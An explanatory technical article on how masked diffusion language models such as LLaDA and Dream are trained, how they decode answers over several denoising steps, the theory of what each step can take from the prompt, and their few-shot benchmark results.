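# How masked diffusion language models use prompt context across denoising steps

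## How a masked diffusion language model turns a prompt into text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up text. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time from left to right and predict each token using only those before it. A masked diffusion model learns to restore tokens that have been replaced by a mask symbol. To generate text, it starts with a row of masks after the prompt and fills them in over several passes. In each pass, it predicts the masked tokens using the whole prompt and every token written so far, on either side of a mask.

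The name "diffusion" comes from image generation, where a network learns to remove noise from pictures and can then generate one from pure noise. In text, masks replace the noise. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) scaled this method up to LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their recipe is worth learning first because the other masked models described below mostly follow it, with a few differences.

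People prompt these models much as they prompt autoregressive ones. A prompt may contain demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples, followed by a query, the new question the model has to answer. Doing a task from such a prompt without changing the network's weights is called in-context learning. Since the weights stay fixed, the model has to get any information from the demonstrations during the passes that produce the answer.

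### Training: hiding tokens and restoring them

Training examples come from a forward process that replaces tokens in clean text with masks. For each passage, the training program draws a number t between 0 and 1, then masks each token independently with probability t. At t = 0 the text is intact, and at t = 1 every token is masked. A passage of 100 tokens at t = 0.3 will have about 30 masks, scattered at random. The program does all the masking in one step rather than gradually, then passes the result to the network.

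The network then outputs, for every masked position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The loss that Nie and colleagues minimise is, in slightly simpler notation than theirs,

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid z)\right)$$

Here x is the clean text, z is the damaged copy the network receives, and H is the set of masked positions. The mean is taken over training texts, values of t and random maskings. The sum covers only the positions in H, so visible tokens add nothing to the loss. The penalty at each masked position is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 2.3 if it was one tenth.

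The factor 1/t gives each mask more weight when fewer tokens are masked, which keeps the total weight about the same at every noise level. In a passage of 100 tokens, t = 0.1 gives about 10 masks with weight 10 each, and t = 0.9 gives about 90 masks with weight 1.1 each, so the total is about 100 in both cases. This weighting also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which autoregressive training minimises directly. The theory in the next section starts from this bound.

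Older masked language models such as BERT also learned to predict masked tokens, but at a fixed masking ratio. LLaDA trains at every ratio. Generation requires this because the answer is fully masked on the first pass and may have only one masked token left on the last.

During pre-training, any token in the text can be masked. Nie and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only the response. The formula stays the same, with the prompt added to the network's input. They also padded short responses with end-of-text tokens and trained the network to predict these like any others, which lets LLaDA give a short answer in a long answer region.

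### Generation: four masks, four passes

A denoising step is one full pass of the network over the prompt and the answer region, after which tokens replace some of the masks. The network predicts a token for every mask, and the sampler, a rule outside the network, determines which predictions to keep. Committing a position means replacing its mask with a token that the standard sampler will not change afterwards.

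Take a prompt with two demonstrations and a query, for a task that the prompt never states, writing four words in reverse order:

> pen cup hat box → box hat cup pen ; fig oak elm ash → ash elm oak fig ; key jar bed fan →

Suppose every word and symbol is one token, so the prompt is 25 tokens long. The user has to set the length of the answer region and the number of steps in advance; here both are four. The table shows one possible run, where □ is a mask. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

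| Step | Input to the network | Predictions at the masked positions | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole prompt + □ □ □ □ | fan 0.62, jar 0.31, jar 0.38, key 0.71 | key, in fourth place |
| 2 | whole prompt + □ □ □ key | fan 0.80, jar 0.36, jar 0.41 | fan, in first place |
| 3 | whole prompt + fan □ □ key | bed 0.58, jar 0.66 | jar, in third place |
| 4 | whole prompt + fan □ jar key | bed 0.93 | bed, in second place |

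The sampler reverses the forward process, which determines how many tokens it unmasks at each step. When it moves from noise level t to a lower level s, a share s/t of the masks should remain. With four masks and four equal steps, three masks should remain after the step from t = 1 to s = 3/4, two after the step from 3/4 to 1/2, and so on until none are left.

At the first two steps, the network's best guess for the second position is "jar", which is wrong, but the sampler discards it both times. With a single step, the sampler would have committed every token at once and produced "fan jar jar key". Within a step, the network predicts a separate distribution for each position, so its prediction for one middle position can't depend on the token the sampler will pick for the other. Using more steps takes longer but leaves fewer of these conflicts, so the number of steps sets the tradeoff between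 speed and quality.

Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean discarding predictions that the sampler has just made. In the reverse process as they define it, a token that is visible at one step stays unchanged at the next. The word "remasking" has caused some confusion. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), for instance, describes it as a way to refine uncertain tokens over several rounds, which is true of the discarded predictions but not of committed tokens.

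The forward process masks tokens at random, so its exact reverse would also choose at random which predictions to keep. In practice, LLaDA can instead use low-confidence remasking, which keeps the predictions with the highest probability and returns the rest to masks. Nie and colleagues took this rule from an image generator. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, uses the same rule and reports that it consistently improves results across tasks. The table also follows this rule. Under it, the prompt affects the order in which tokens are written as well as which tokens are written, because a demonstration that makes the network more confident about one position moves that position earlier in the order.

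The other common departure from random order is block decoding, which Nie and colleagues call semi-autoregressive remasking. The sampler divides the answer region into blocks and finishes them from left to right, choosing the order of positions only within the current block. With blocks of two tokens in the example, the sampler would have had to fill in "fan" and its neighbour before "key", however high the probability of "key". With blocks of one token, the order is strictly left to right, as in an autoregressive model. Unlike an autoregressive model, though, LLaDA starts from a fully masked response, so the later blocks are already in the input as masks while the sampler fills the first, and the network can attend to them.

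### What the network recomputes, and what survives a step

LLaDA and Dream, a second masked model introduced below, are Transformers, like most autoregressive models. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a representation of the token or mask at that position. Each layer adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, the network turns the vector into probabilities over the vocabulary.

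Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from the residual stream. Position i then reads from position j with weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the key vectors, and the head adds a transformed sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, to the stream at i. In an autoregressive model a "causal mask" (no relation of the mask symbol) sets the weight to zero wherever j comes after i. LLaDA has no causal mask, so attention runs in both directions: the answer positions read the prompt, and the prompt positions read the answer region.

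In an autoregressive model, later text cannot alter what the network computed at the prompt, so the model can process the prompt once, store the keys and values (the "KV cache") and reuse them exactly. In LLaDA, the prompt positions also read the answer region, so the prompt's internal vectors can change between steps even though its tokens do not. The first layer computes the same keys and values for the prompt each time, but from the second layer on they can shift as the answer region changes. Nie and colleagues therefore call LLaDA incompatible with KV caching, and the standard procedure runs the full sequence through the network at every step. For the toy prompt, that means processing 29 positions in each of four steps, or 116 in all. An autoregressive model with a cache would process 28 (the 25 prompt tokens, then the first three answer tokens). Engineers still have strong reasons to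 cache the prompt's values, but in a model of this kind the cached values only approximate those from a fresh pass.

Only the tokens and the remaining masks carry over from one step to the next. In the first step in the table, the network computes a residual stream at every position and a probability of 0.62 for "fan" at the first position. The sampler keeps "key" and discards everything else. At the second step the first position is still masked, so the network has to predict "fan" again, using the prompt and "key". LLaDA's network does not receive the step number as an input, so it can infer how far the answer has progressed only from the tokens and the remaining masks.

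The standard sampler passes only the token sequence from one step to the next, meaning which tokens are in the answer region and where. An autoregressive model with a cache keeps more information, because later positions can also use the internal vectors of every earlier position. If a masked diffusion model spreads a computation over several steps, it has to pass the intermediate results through committed tokens or recompute them.

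### The induction circuit of autoregressive models

In research on the internals of neural networks, a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The standard example for in-context learning is the induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It completes the pattern A B ... A with B. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". It does this even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

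Two attention heads in different layers do the work:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of B reads from the position just before it. The residual stream at B now carries the information "the token before this one was A".
2. In a later layer, an induction head works at the second A. Its query vector matches keys that carry "the token before this one was A", so its attention goes to B.
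3. The same head copies the identity of B into the stream at the second A, where the network makes its prediction for the next position.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads of this kind account for much of the in-context learning in Transformers. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational, since it showed that the heads appear in the same short stretch of training in which the models become markedly better at using earlier context.

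The circuit does not carry over unchanged to a masked diffusion model, and the first obstacle is the position where the prediction is made. An autoregressive model makes it at the second A, so the token to search for is already there. LLaDA predicts a hidden token at the hidden position itself, which contains only a mask. Some component has to bring in the information that the neighboring token is A before any head can find an earlier A. Dream, like an autoregressive model, predicts each token from the position before it, so a head can still search from the second A.

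Attention in both directions also lets the model use information that the autoregressive circuit cannot. In A B ... □ B, the visible B to the right of the gap is a good clue that the gap should hold A. However, if the second A belongs to the answer, it may be masked for the first few steps, and until the sampler commits it, a head that searches for A has nothing certain to match.

### The models, their origins and their noise

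Only some systems described as diffusion language models are known to use masks. The table lists those mentioned most often.

| Model | Maker | Starting point | Weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Renmin University of China, Ant Group | trained from scratch | open | masks |
| DiffuLLaMA | Gong and colleagues | LLaMA, autoregressive | open | masks |
| Dream | University of Hong Kong, Huawei | Qwen2.5, autoregressive | open | masks |
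| Mercury | Inception Labs | undisclosed | closed | undisclosed |
| Gemini Diffusion | Google DeepMind | a Gemini model's architecture | closed | undisclosed |
| DiffusionGemma | Google DeepMind | Gemma 4, autoregressive | open | random tokens |

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, so it is the better model for studying what masked training produces by itself. DiffuLLaMA and Dream began as autoregressive models and were then trained further to fill in masked tokens. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5 and trained on 580 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as LLaDA. A mechanism found in Dream may therefore come from Qwen2.5 rather than from masked training.

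Dream also weights the training loss differently. Ye and colleagues replace the single factor 1/t with a separate weight for each masked token. This weight increases with the number of visible tokens around the masked token, and nearer ones count more. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion family, one of the newer sets of open models, also uses masks and is trained with a joint autoregressive and diffusion objective.

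Mercury is a commercial family of models that customers use through an interface on Inception's servers. In *Mercury*, Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025) reported speeds of up to 1,109 tokens a second for the coding version. They wrote that generation starts from "random noise", which they defined only as a sample from a known prior distribution, without mentioning masks or random tokens. *Text Generation by Diffusion*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, points to an October 2023 paper by one of Inception's co-founders in which the most successful experiments used masking. Mercury may therefore use masks too, but this is only a reasonable guess.

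Public descriptions of Gemini Diffusion suggest that it starts from random tokens rather than masks. Google's *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (2025) describes converting "random noise" into text or code, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page describes refining noise step by step. In the talk *Text Diffusion*, DeepMind researcher O'Donoghue (2026) explained the general method using random vocabulary tokens as the noise. He also showed Gemini Diffusion solving an arithmetic problem. The answer at the top of the response was 60 after one pass, 49 after two and 39, the correct value, after three.

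A model that can overwrite its own tokens would behave like that, but so would a masked model whose display included predictions it had not yet committed, like the "jar" that turned into "bed" in the example above. The demonstration therefore doesn't show which noise the model used, and O'Donoghue did not say outright.

DiffusionGemma is the only one of the three that is easy to classify, and it is not a masked diffusion model. The DiffusionGemma Team at Google DeepMind (2026) state in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* that they use uniform diffusion "rather than masked diffusion". Generation starts from a block of 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* calls these "random placeholder tokens", which readers could mistake for masks.

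DiffusionGemma differs from LLaDA and Dream in every way that matters for prompt use. It reads the prompt once, with causal attention, and caches it exactly. Attention is bidirectional only within the current block. The sampler can revise tokens it has already accepted until the block is finished. The model also feeds a summary of its last predictions into the next pass. For each position, this summary is an average of token representations, weighted by their predicted probabilities and passed through a small network. In the toy example, the second pass would have received some trace of the 0.62 for "fan", whereas LLaDA's sampler passes on only a mask. Findings about DiffusionGemma are therefore weak evidence about LLaDA or Dream, and vice versa.

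## Theory: what each denoising step can take from the prompt

The training loss described above has a best possible solution that theorists can derive without training a network. At each masked position, the ideal prediction is the probability of each token in clean text, given the prompt and the visible answer tokens. This prediction does not depend on the noise level t, which limits how a model's use of the prompt can change from one step to the next.

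### Why the noise level drops out

Call the prompt c, the full answer x, and its partly masked copy z. The answer has L tokens, n of them masked. At noise level t, the forward process turns x into z with probability tⁿ(1−t)ᴸ⁻ⁿ if x agrees with z at every visible position, and with probability 0 if it does not. Every candidate answer that fits the visible tokens gets the same factor, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule:

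$$p(x \mid z, c, t) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x \mid c)\; t^{n}(1-t)^{L-n}}{\sum_{x' \text{ fits } z} p_{\mathrm{data}}(x' \mid c)\; t^{n}(1-t)^{L-n}} = p_{\mathrm{data}}(x \mid c, \text{visible tokens})$$

The masks fall at random, so the fact that a position is masked carries no information about the word behind it.

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved this for an older kind of masked model, which outputs ratios between the probabilities of two noisy sequences. Each ratio is the clean-text probability of a token multiplied by a number that depends only on the time. With LLaDA's noise schedule, that number is (1−t)/t, which is 4 at t = 0.2 and 0.25 at t = 0.8. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion for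 models that output probabilities directly, assuming a network of unlimited capacity. It also showed that reweighting the loss by the number of masks does not change the ideal prediction. The same should hold for Dream's weights, which depend only on where the masks are.

Ou and colleagues tested the idea by removing the time input from a network about the size of GPT-2. With the same loss, the smaller of their two model sizes had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) without it on all five test sets, for example 38.8 against 41.8 on WikiText2. So a network can do without the time input, as LLaDA does. It may still estimate the noise level from the fraction of masked tokens, which, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out, is nearly equal to t in a long sequence. The section on small trained models describes evidence that some networks do this.

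For an ideal model, then, an early step differs from a late one only in which tokens are visible. In the word-reversal example, once "key" is in place, the ideal prediction for the first word is the same whether the sampler runs for four steps or a hundred. An ideal model therefore can't have separate reading and writing phases set by the step number. Its use of the prompt can change only because of the tokens committed so far.

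### One network for every order

Because training masks tokens at random, a masked diffusion model has to predict each token from any subset of the others. A four-token answer has 32 combinations of a position to predict and a set of other tokens that are visible, compared with four in left-to-right prediction.

Ou and colleagues proved that the masked diffusion loss equals the average loss of an autoregressive model over all possible orders:

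$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = \mathrm{mean}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{L} -\log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi(k)} \mid c,\, x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(k-1)}\big)\right)$$

Here π is an order in which to write the L tokens, and the mean gives each order equal weight. For example, four tokens can be written in 24 orders. Hoogeboom and colleagues had already connected the two kinds of model, and Ou and colleagues extended the equivalence to several versions of the loss.

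Generation has the same structure. Zheng and colleagues considered the reverse process in the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, where only one mask changes at a time and every remaining mask is equally likely to be next. A sampler can therefore skip the intervals in which nothing changes. It picks a masked position at random, fills it from the network's prediction and repeats. This produces exactly the same distribution of texts as the original process, and in their tests it ran up to 20 times faster.

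With ideal predictions, every unmasking order produces the same distribution of answers, because each order is a way to apply the chain rule of probability. The order can even depend on the prompt and the tokens already written, as long as the sampler chooses each position before drawing its token. But Ou and colleagues note that a trained network will generally assign inconsistent probabilities to the same text in different orders.

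### How much each committed token needs from the prompt

Mutual information, written I(A; P), measures how much knowing the prompt P reduces uncertainty about the answer A, on average over many prompts. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options. If the sampler commits the answer in two parts, A₁ and then A₂, the information splits as follows:

$$I(A; P) = I(A_1; P) + I(A_2; P \mid A_1)$$

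The last term is the information the prompt adds about A₂ once A₁ is known. Any fixed order gives the same total, but the split between the terms can differ. If the sampler chooses the order by confidence, the order also depends on the prompt, so the choice of position can carry some of the information.

Suppose the correct answer is "New York" for half of the prompts and "Los Angeles" for the other half, and each answer is two tokens long. The prompt then supplies one bit of information about the answer. If the sampler commits "New" first, that choice uses the whole bit. Only "York" can follow, so the prompt adds no information about the second token. The same is true if the sampler commits "York" first, since the other token must be "New".

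Other prompts divide their information differently. Suppose one prompt asks for "heads" or "tails" at random and then the same word again, while another asks for the opposite word second. The first word is a coin toss under both prompts, so the whole bit that distinguishes them is used in predicting the second word.

In the word-reversal example, the query supplies the words, and the demonstrations show how to rearrange them. Suppose that, without the demonstrations, all 24 rearrangements of four words would be equally likely, and that the sampler uses the same order as before.

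| Step | Committed | Rearrangements possible before the step | Bits needed from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key, in fourth place | 24 | 2.00 |
| 2 | fan, in first place | 6 | 1.58 |
| 3 | jar, in third place | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | bed, in second place | 1 | 0 |

By the last step, the partial answer has made the demonstrations redundant, so an ideal model could write "bed" without them. It would still need the query, which is the only place where the missing word appears.

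These figures measure the information a prediction requires from the prompt, which may be less than what the network reads. A network that rereads the whole prompt before writing "York" gives the same output as one that ignores it, so the two can't be distinguished mathematically. Researchers have to intervene on the network or record its decoding to find out which happens, as later sections describe.

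Mutual information also appears in the training loss. Casado Noguerales, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) proved in *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* that the lowest attainable loss equals the entropy of the data, which is the average uncertainty about a text before any of it is visible. Any loss above this minimum comes from limited capacity or imperfect training. By the same theorem, the minimum loss on answers when the prompt is visible equals the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known. Showing the prompt therefore lowers the minimum by exactly the mutual information I(A; P), which in the city example takes it from one bit to zero.

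### Committing several tokens at once

So far the sampler has committed one token at a time. Committing two in the same step means choosing the second from a prediction made before the first was known. Zheng and colleagues describe this as reusing an old network output and class it as an approximation.

If a prompt leaves "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely, the correct prediction is 50% "New" and 50% "Los" at the first position, and 50% "York" and 50% "Angeles" at the second. If the sampler draws both tokens in one step, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, so half of the answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Better predictions can't fix this, because these are already exact. If the prompt had determined the city, both predictions would have been certain and the sampler could have safely drawn both tokens in one step.

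Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, turned this into a general lower bound. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the generated distribution matches the true one. For a set S of tokens committed together, the error is at least

$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in S} H(x_i) - H(S)$$

where H is the uncertainty in bits, given the prompt and the tokens committed earlier. The bound for a whole answer is the sum over its steps, averaged over the possible earlier tokens. In the undecided city example, each token has one bit of uncertainty and the pair also has one, so C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. C is zero when the sampler commits one token per step. It is also zero when the prompt fixes every token.

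Kang and colleagues worked out the bound for simple list operations. For a list of four items committed in a single step, their formulas give these values:

| Task | Minimum error | Correct answers when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0 bits | 100% |
| Replace the item at a given place | 0 bits | 100% |
| Replace one item, chosen at random | 1.25 bits | 42% |
| Put the items in random order | 3.42 bits | 9% |

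Reversing a list of four words is free of this error because the prompt fixes where every word goes, but shuffling the list is not. As lists get longer, the bound for replacing a random item levels off at about 1.44 bits, while the bound for shuffling grows without limit. Committing two tokens at a time slows that growth but doesn't stop it.

To check the formulas, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on individual list operations. They filled in the brackets and commas in advance so that the model had to generate only the items. The results matched the predictions. On the random replacement task with sampling, one-step accuracy approached 1/e, or about 37%. When the sampler always chose the most likely token, accuracy was about 50% with two tokens per step and zero when it filled in the whole list at once.

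That zero matters for confidence-based samplers. When the task is to replace one random item in a list of ten, each item has a 90% chance of staying the same, so keeping it is the confident choice at every position. A sampler that commits every prediction above 80% will therefore replace nothing. In shuffling, by contrast, no position is more than 50% certain until one item is left, so any threshold above 50% makes the sampler decode one token at a time, as it should.

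A prompt can also create dependence between tokens. In the heads-or-tails example, all four pairs of words are equally likely without the instruction, so the two words are independent. The instruction makes the second word depend completely on the first. If the sampler then chooses both words in the same step, it breaks the instruction half the time. A longer or more specific prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that parallel decoding is safe, because it may restrict the combination of tokens without determining each one.

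Real models also mispredict individual positions. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows Ben-Hamu and colleagues in splitting the total error into model error, which comes from these wrong predictions, and joint dependence error, which is the C above. An example in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) seems to involve both. The prompt offers "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", and parallel decoding makes "Harry Wars" the most likely result. If these were the only two options and the individual predictions were exact, "Harry Wars" could not be more likely than both real titles, so the individual predictions must be wrong too.

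The training loss does little to discourage mixtures because it scores each masked position separately. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) points out that a model can match the distribution at every position and still miss the constraints between positions.

### What repeated passes can compute

By the argument so far, an ideal model can write the whole answer in one step if the prompt determines it. A real network also has to compute the answer, and a single pass through a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation. For example, if the prompt contains a long string of zeros and ones and the question is whether the number of ones is even, the string determines the answer, but the network still has to work it out.

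Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied how much computation the denoising steps can add. They compared masked diffusion models with padded looped transformers, which run the same block of layers over the input repeatedly, with blank symbols appended as working space. Each loop corresponds to a denoising step, and the blanks correspond to the answer region. They proved that each kind of model can simulate the other in the same number of rounds.

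A masked model needs more space than a looped transformer to do the same computation. The looped transformer carries its full internal vectors from one round to the next, but the masked model carries only tokens, so it has to write the contents of those vectors into the answer region. This multiplies the space required by the width of the vectors.

They also compared masked models with chain of thought, in which an autoregressive model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A masked model can imitate this by committing one token per step, though in their construction the working space grows with the square of the text length. Most of that space is needed to reproduce left-to-right attention in a network that attends in both directions. Chain of thought can also imitate a masked model, but it needs many more steps because it writes out the contents of the answer region after every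 denoising step.

Masked models have an advantage over chain of thought when parts of a problem can be solved in parallel. In one of Svete and Sabharwal's examples, evaluating an arithmetic expression takes three parallel steps or eleven sequential ones. Masked models can recognise any regular language (a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check) in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length. The even-or-odd question is one example. Chain of thought can't recognise every regular language that quickly unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. With a constant number of steps, masked models in this setting are no more powerful than an ordinary transformer with working space, and cannot answer the even-or-odd question for strings of every length.

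The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- The network stores numbers at a fixed precision, and its width grows with the logarithm of the input length.
- A planner, itself a transformer, chooses which positions to write. It can also rewrite tokens, which the standard sampler for LLaDA cannot do. Svete and Sabharwal show that a model without rewriting can do the same with more space, and that confidence scores can replace a separate planner.
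- The position codes given to the network include the results of divisions that it could not compute itself.

Svete and Sabharwal constructed the weights in these proofs rather than obtaining them by training. They ran no experiments, and they suspect that the planning behaviour would be hard for transformers to learn.

One of their theorems shows that if a transformer in their setting predicts every masked token perfectly and the sampler chooses positions at random, the model can't solve any problem that is too hard for a single pass. In a random order, the final answer may come before any intermediate results. A perfect predictor would then have to get the answer right from the prompt alone, so one pass would have been enough. For harder problems, no fixed-size transformer can predict perfectly at every masking pattern, and the order of writing starts to matter. The model may be able to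 use some information in the prompt only after it has written intermediate results.

### How far trained models are from the ideal

These theorems concern ideal predictions and hand-constructed weights, so they don't describe how trained networks such as LLaDA or Dream use a prompt. A trained network could differ from both. One way to test for this is to change the order in which the model writes tokens and see whether its answers change.

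Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026), in *Where-to-Unmask*, did this with LLaDA and Dream, fine-tuned separately for each task. The sampler committed one token per step and always chose the most likely token, so only the order varied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on 9×9 Sudoku.

| Order of writing | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, Sudoku | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, Sudoku |
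|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Left to right | 50.5 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Most confident first | 60.0 | 10.5 | 39.5 | 21.0 |
| Chosen using the correct answer | 84.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 99.5 |

Sudoku is a cleaner test than GSM8K for comparing decoding orders because a proper puzzle has only one solution. The prompt therefore determines every cell, and an ideal predictor would score 100% in any order. GSM8K solutions can be worded in many ways, so an ideal predictor that always takes the most likely token could reach different solutions in different orders.

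The sampler in the last row uses the correct answer to choose which position to fill next. At each step it picks the one where the network most clearly favors the right token over its rivals, so the order reveals part of the solution. The 99.5% result shows that at nearly every step the network's top guess was correct for at least one empty cell, but not that the network could have identified which guess was correct. When the sampler relied on the network's own confidence, both models failed on about 80% of the puzzles or more, although the prompt contained all the information they needed.

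## Benchmarks: how well these models learn from examples and passages in the prompt

Asano and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on each task before testing them. Most benchmarks instead use few-shot prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few demonstrations, called "shots", in the prompt.

### Scores at a fixed number of demonstrations

Ye and colleagues tested Dream and LLaDA under the same protocol as two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. All four were base models, not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives percentage scores on the tasks that came with demonstrations.

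| Task | Shots | Dream 7B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 3 | 57.9 | 47.4 | 63.9 | 62.7 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 5 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 8 | 77.2 | 70.9 | 78.9 | 55.3 |
| MATH (competition math) | 4 | 39.6 | 30.7 | 41.1 | 18.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 5 | 36.6 | 30.4 | 35.5 | 30.6 |
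| MBPP (short programs) | 4 | 56.2 | 39.0 | 63.6 | 49.2 |
| Countdown | 8 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Sudoku | 8 | 81.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Trip planning | 2 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 8.7 |

Dream scores close to Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, on most tasks, but it is well behind on BBH and MBPP and far ahead on the three planning tasks. LLaDA easily beats Llama 3 at math but trails it by 15 points on BBH and 10 on MBPP. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over six times as many as LLaDA, so these results show that masked training can produce a competitive few-shot model.

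In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to reach a fifth. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the numbers are 81, 84, 82 and 42, and the target is 41. Dream wrote 82 − 81 = 1, 84 − 1 = 83, 83 − 42 = 41, while Qwen2.5 ended at 13.33. The Sudoku prompt they print uses a 4×4 grid, which is much easier than the 9×9 puzzles in the previous section.

These scores depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the model. Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026), in *dLLM*, reimplemented the training, decoding and evaluation of several diffusion models. They report scores that closely match the official ones, but matching them required copying the preprocessing, decoding settings and postprocessing separately for each model and task. Changing a single setting, such as the number of tokens committed per step, could lower a score sharply.

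Another table in the same paper uses a different group's evaluation pipeline and gives very different scores from Ye and colleagues'. Base Dream scores 49.1 on GSM8K, 28 points lower than in their results, and falls behind base LLaDA at 64.7. On Sudoku, Dream scores 1.1 and LLaDA 0.3. The two pipelines may use different prompts, puzzles, scoring rules and decoding settings, so it makes sense to compare models only within one pipeline.

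### Accuracy as the number of demonstrations grows

Even within one pipeline, an eight-shot score combines what the model could already do with what the demonstrations added, which may be very little. In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) ran the instruction-tuned versions of both models on GSM8K with and without demonstrations. LLaDA's score rose from 70.8% with no demonstrations to 73.1% with 16, while Dream's fell from 81.0% to 79.3%, so the demonstrations seem to have slightly hurt Dream. Scores on the planning tasks may also reflect more than learning from examples, because the Sudoku prompt already states the rules in words.

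Demonstrations can also improve a model's score without teaching it the task, because they show the answer format and the label names as well as the rule that connects inputs to answers. For example, a model that can already recognise a favourable film review may only need to learn that the expected answer is "positive" rather than "good".

In the workshop paper *In-Context Learning in Diffusion Language Models*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 20. They compared LLaDA with Llama 3 and Dream with Qwen2.5, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The tasks were standard text classification: news topics (AG News), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes), and three tasks from GLUE, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The masked models matched the autoregressive ones, and all stopped improving after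 about four demonstrations. Piskorz and colleagues attribute the early plateau to how much the models had already learned about sentiment and entailment.

They therefore added 23 more abstract tasks. In most of these, the demonstrations show a list of words with one letter marked as the answer, and the model has to infer the criterion, such as "choose the color" or "choose the shortest word". The masked models again kept up. The one clear exception was counting the letters in a word, where they did much worse.

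Another test reversed the two labels of a sentiment task after 50 demonstrations. LLaDA and Dream switched to the reversed labels as more demonstrations followed, about as fast as the autoregressive models. Knowledge of sentiment can't produce that switch, so the models must have learned the reversed mapping from the prompt.

Every correct answer in these experiments was a single token, and the prompt contained a single mask, so the masked models answered in one denoising step. The results show that a masked model can learn about as much from demonstrations in one pass over the prompt as an autoregressive model does, but they don't show how a masked model uses demonstrations over many steps. The models also ran at 4-bit precision, which may have hidden small differences between them.

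Xue, Li and Saha (2026) tested longer answers in *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models*. For each query, they drew 16 demonstrations and built five prompts from the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of them, so that only the number of demonstrations changed. The table shows how often LLaDA 1.5 gave the right answer.

| Task | What the demonstrations have to convey | 1 shot | 16 shots |
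|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 with arbitrary labels | which letter stands for which sentiment | 14.0% | 76.5% |
| List Functions–Easy | a hidden rule, such as reversing a list | 33.3% | 74.7% |
| SALT repetition | an invented vocabulary and a repetition rule | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Movie Director | which detail to extract from a question | 64.1% | 94.9% |

Prior knowledge helps much less on these tasks. For SST-2, Xue and colleagues replaced the sentiment labels with two capital letters chosen separately for each prompt. The model therefore can't learn during training that F, for example, means a negative review, and a single demonstration shows it only one of the two letters.

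In SALT, the model translates English words into invented ones and repeats some of them. In the paper's example, the invented word for "pollinate" appears in the second demonstration but not the first, so the model can't know the answer to the query with only one demonstration. Part of the rise from 0 to 99% therefore comes from the prompt containing more of the words, so the task is partly lookup.

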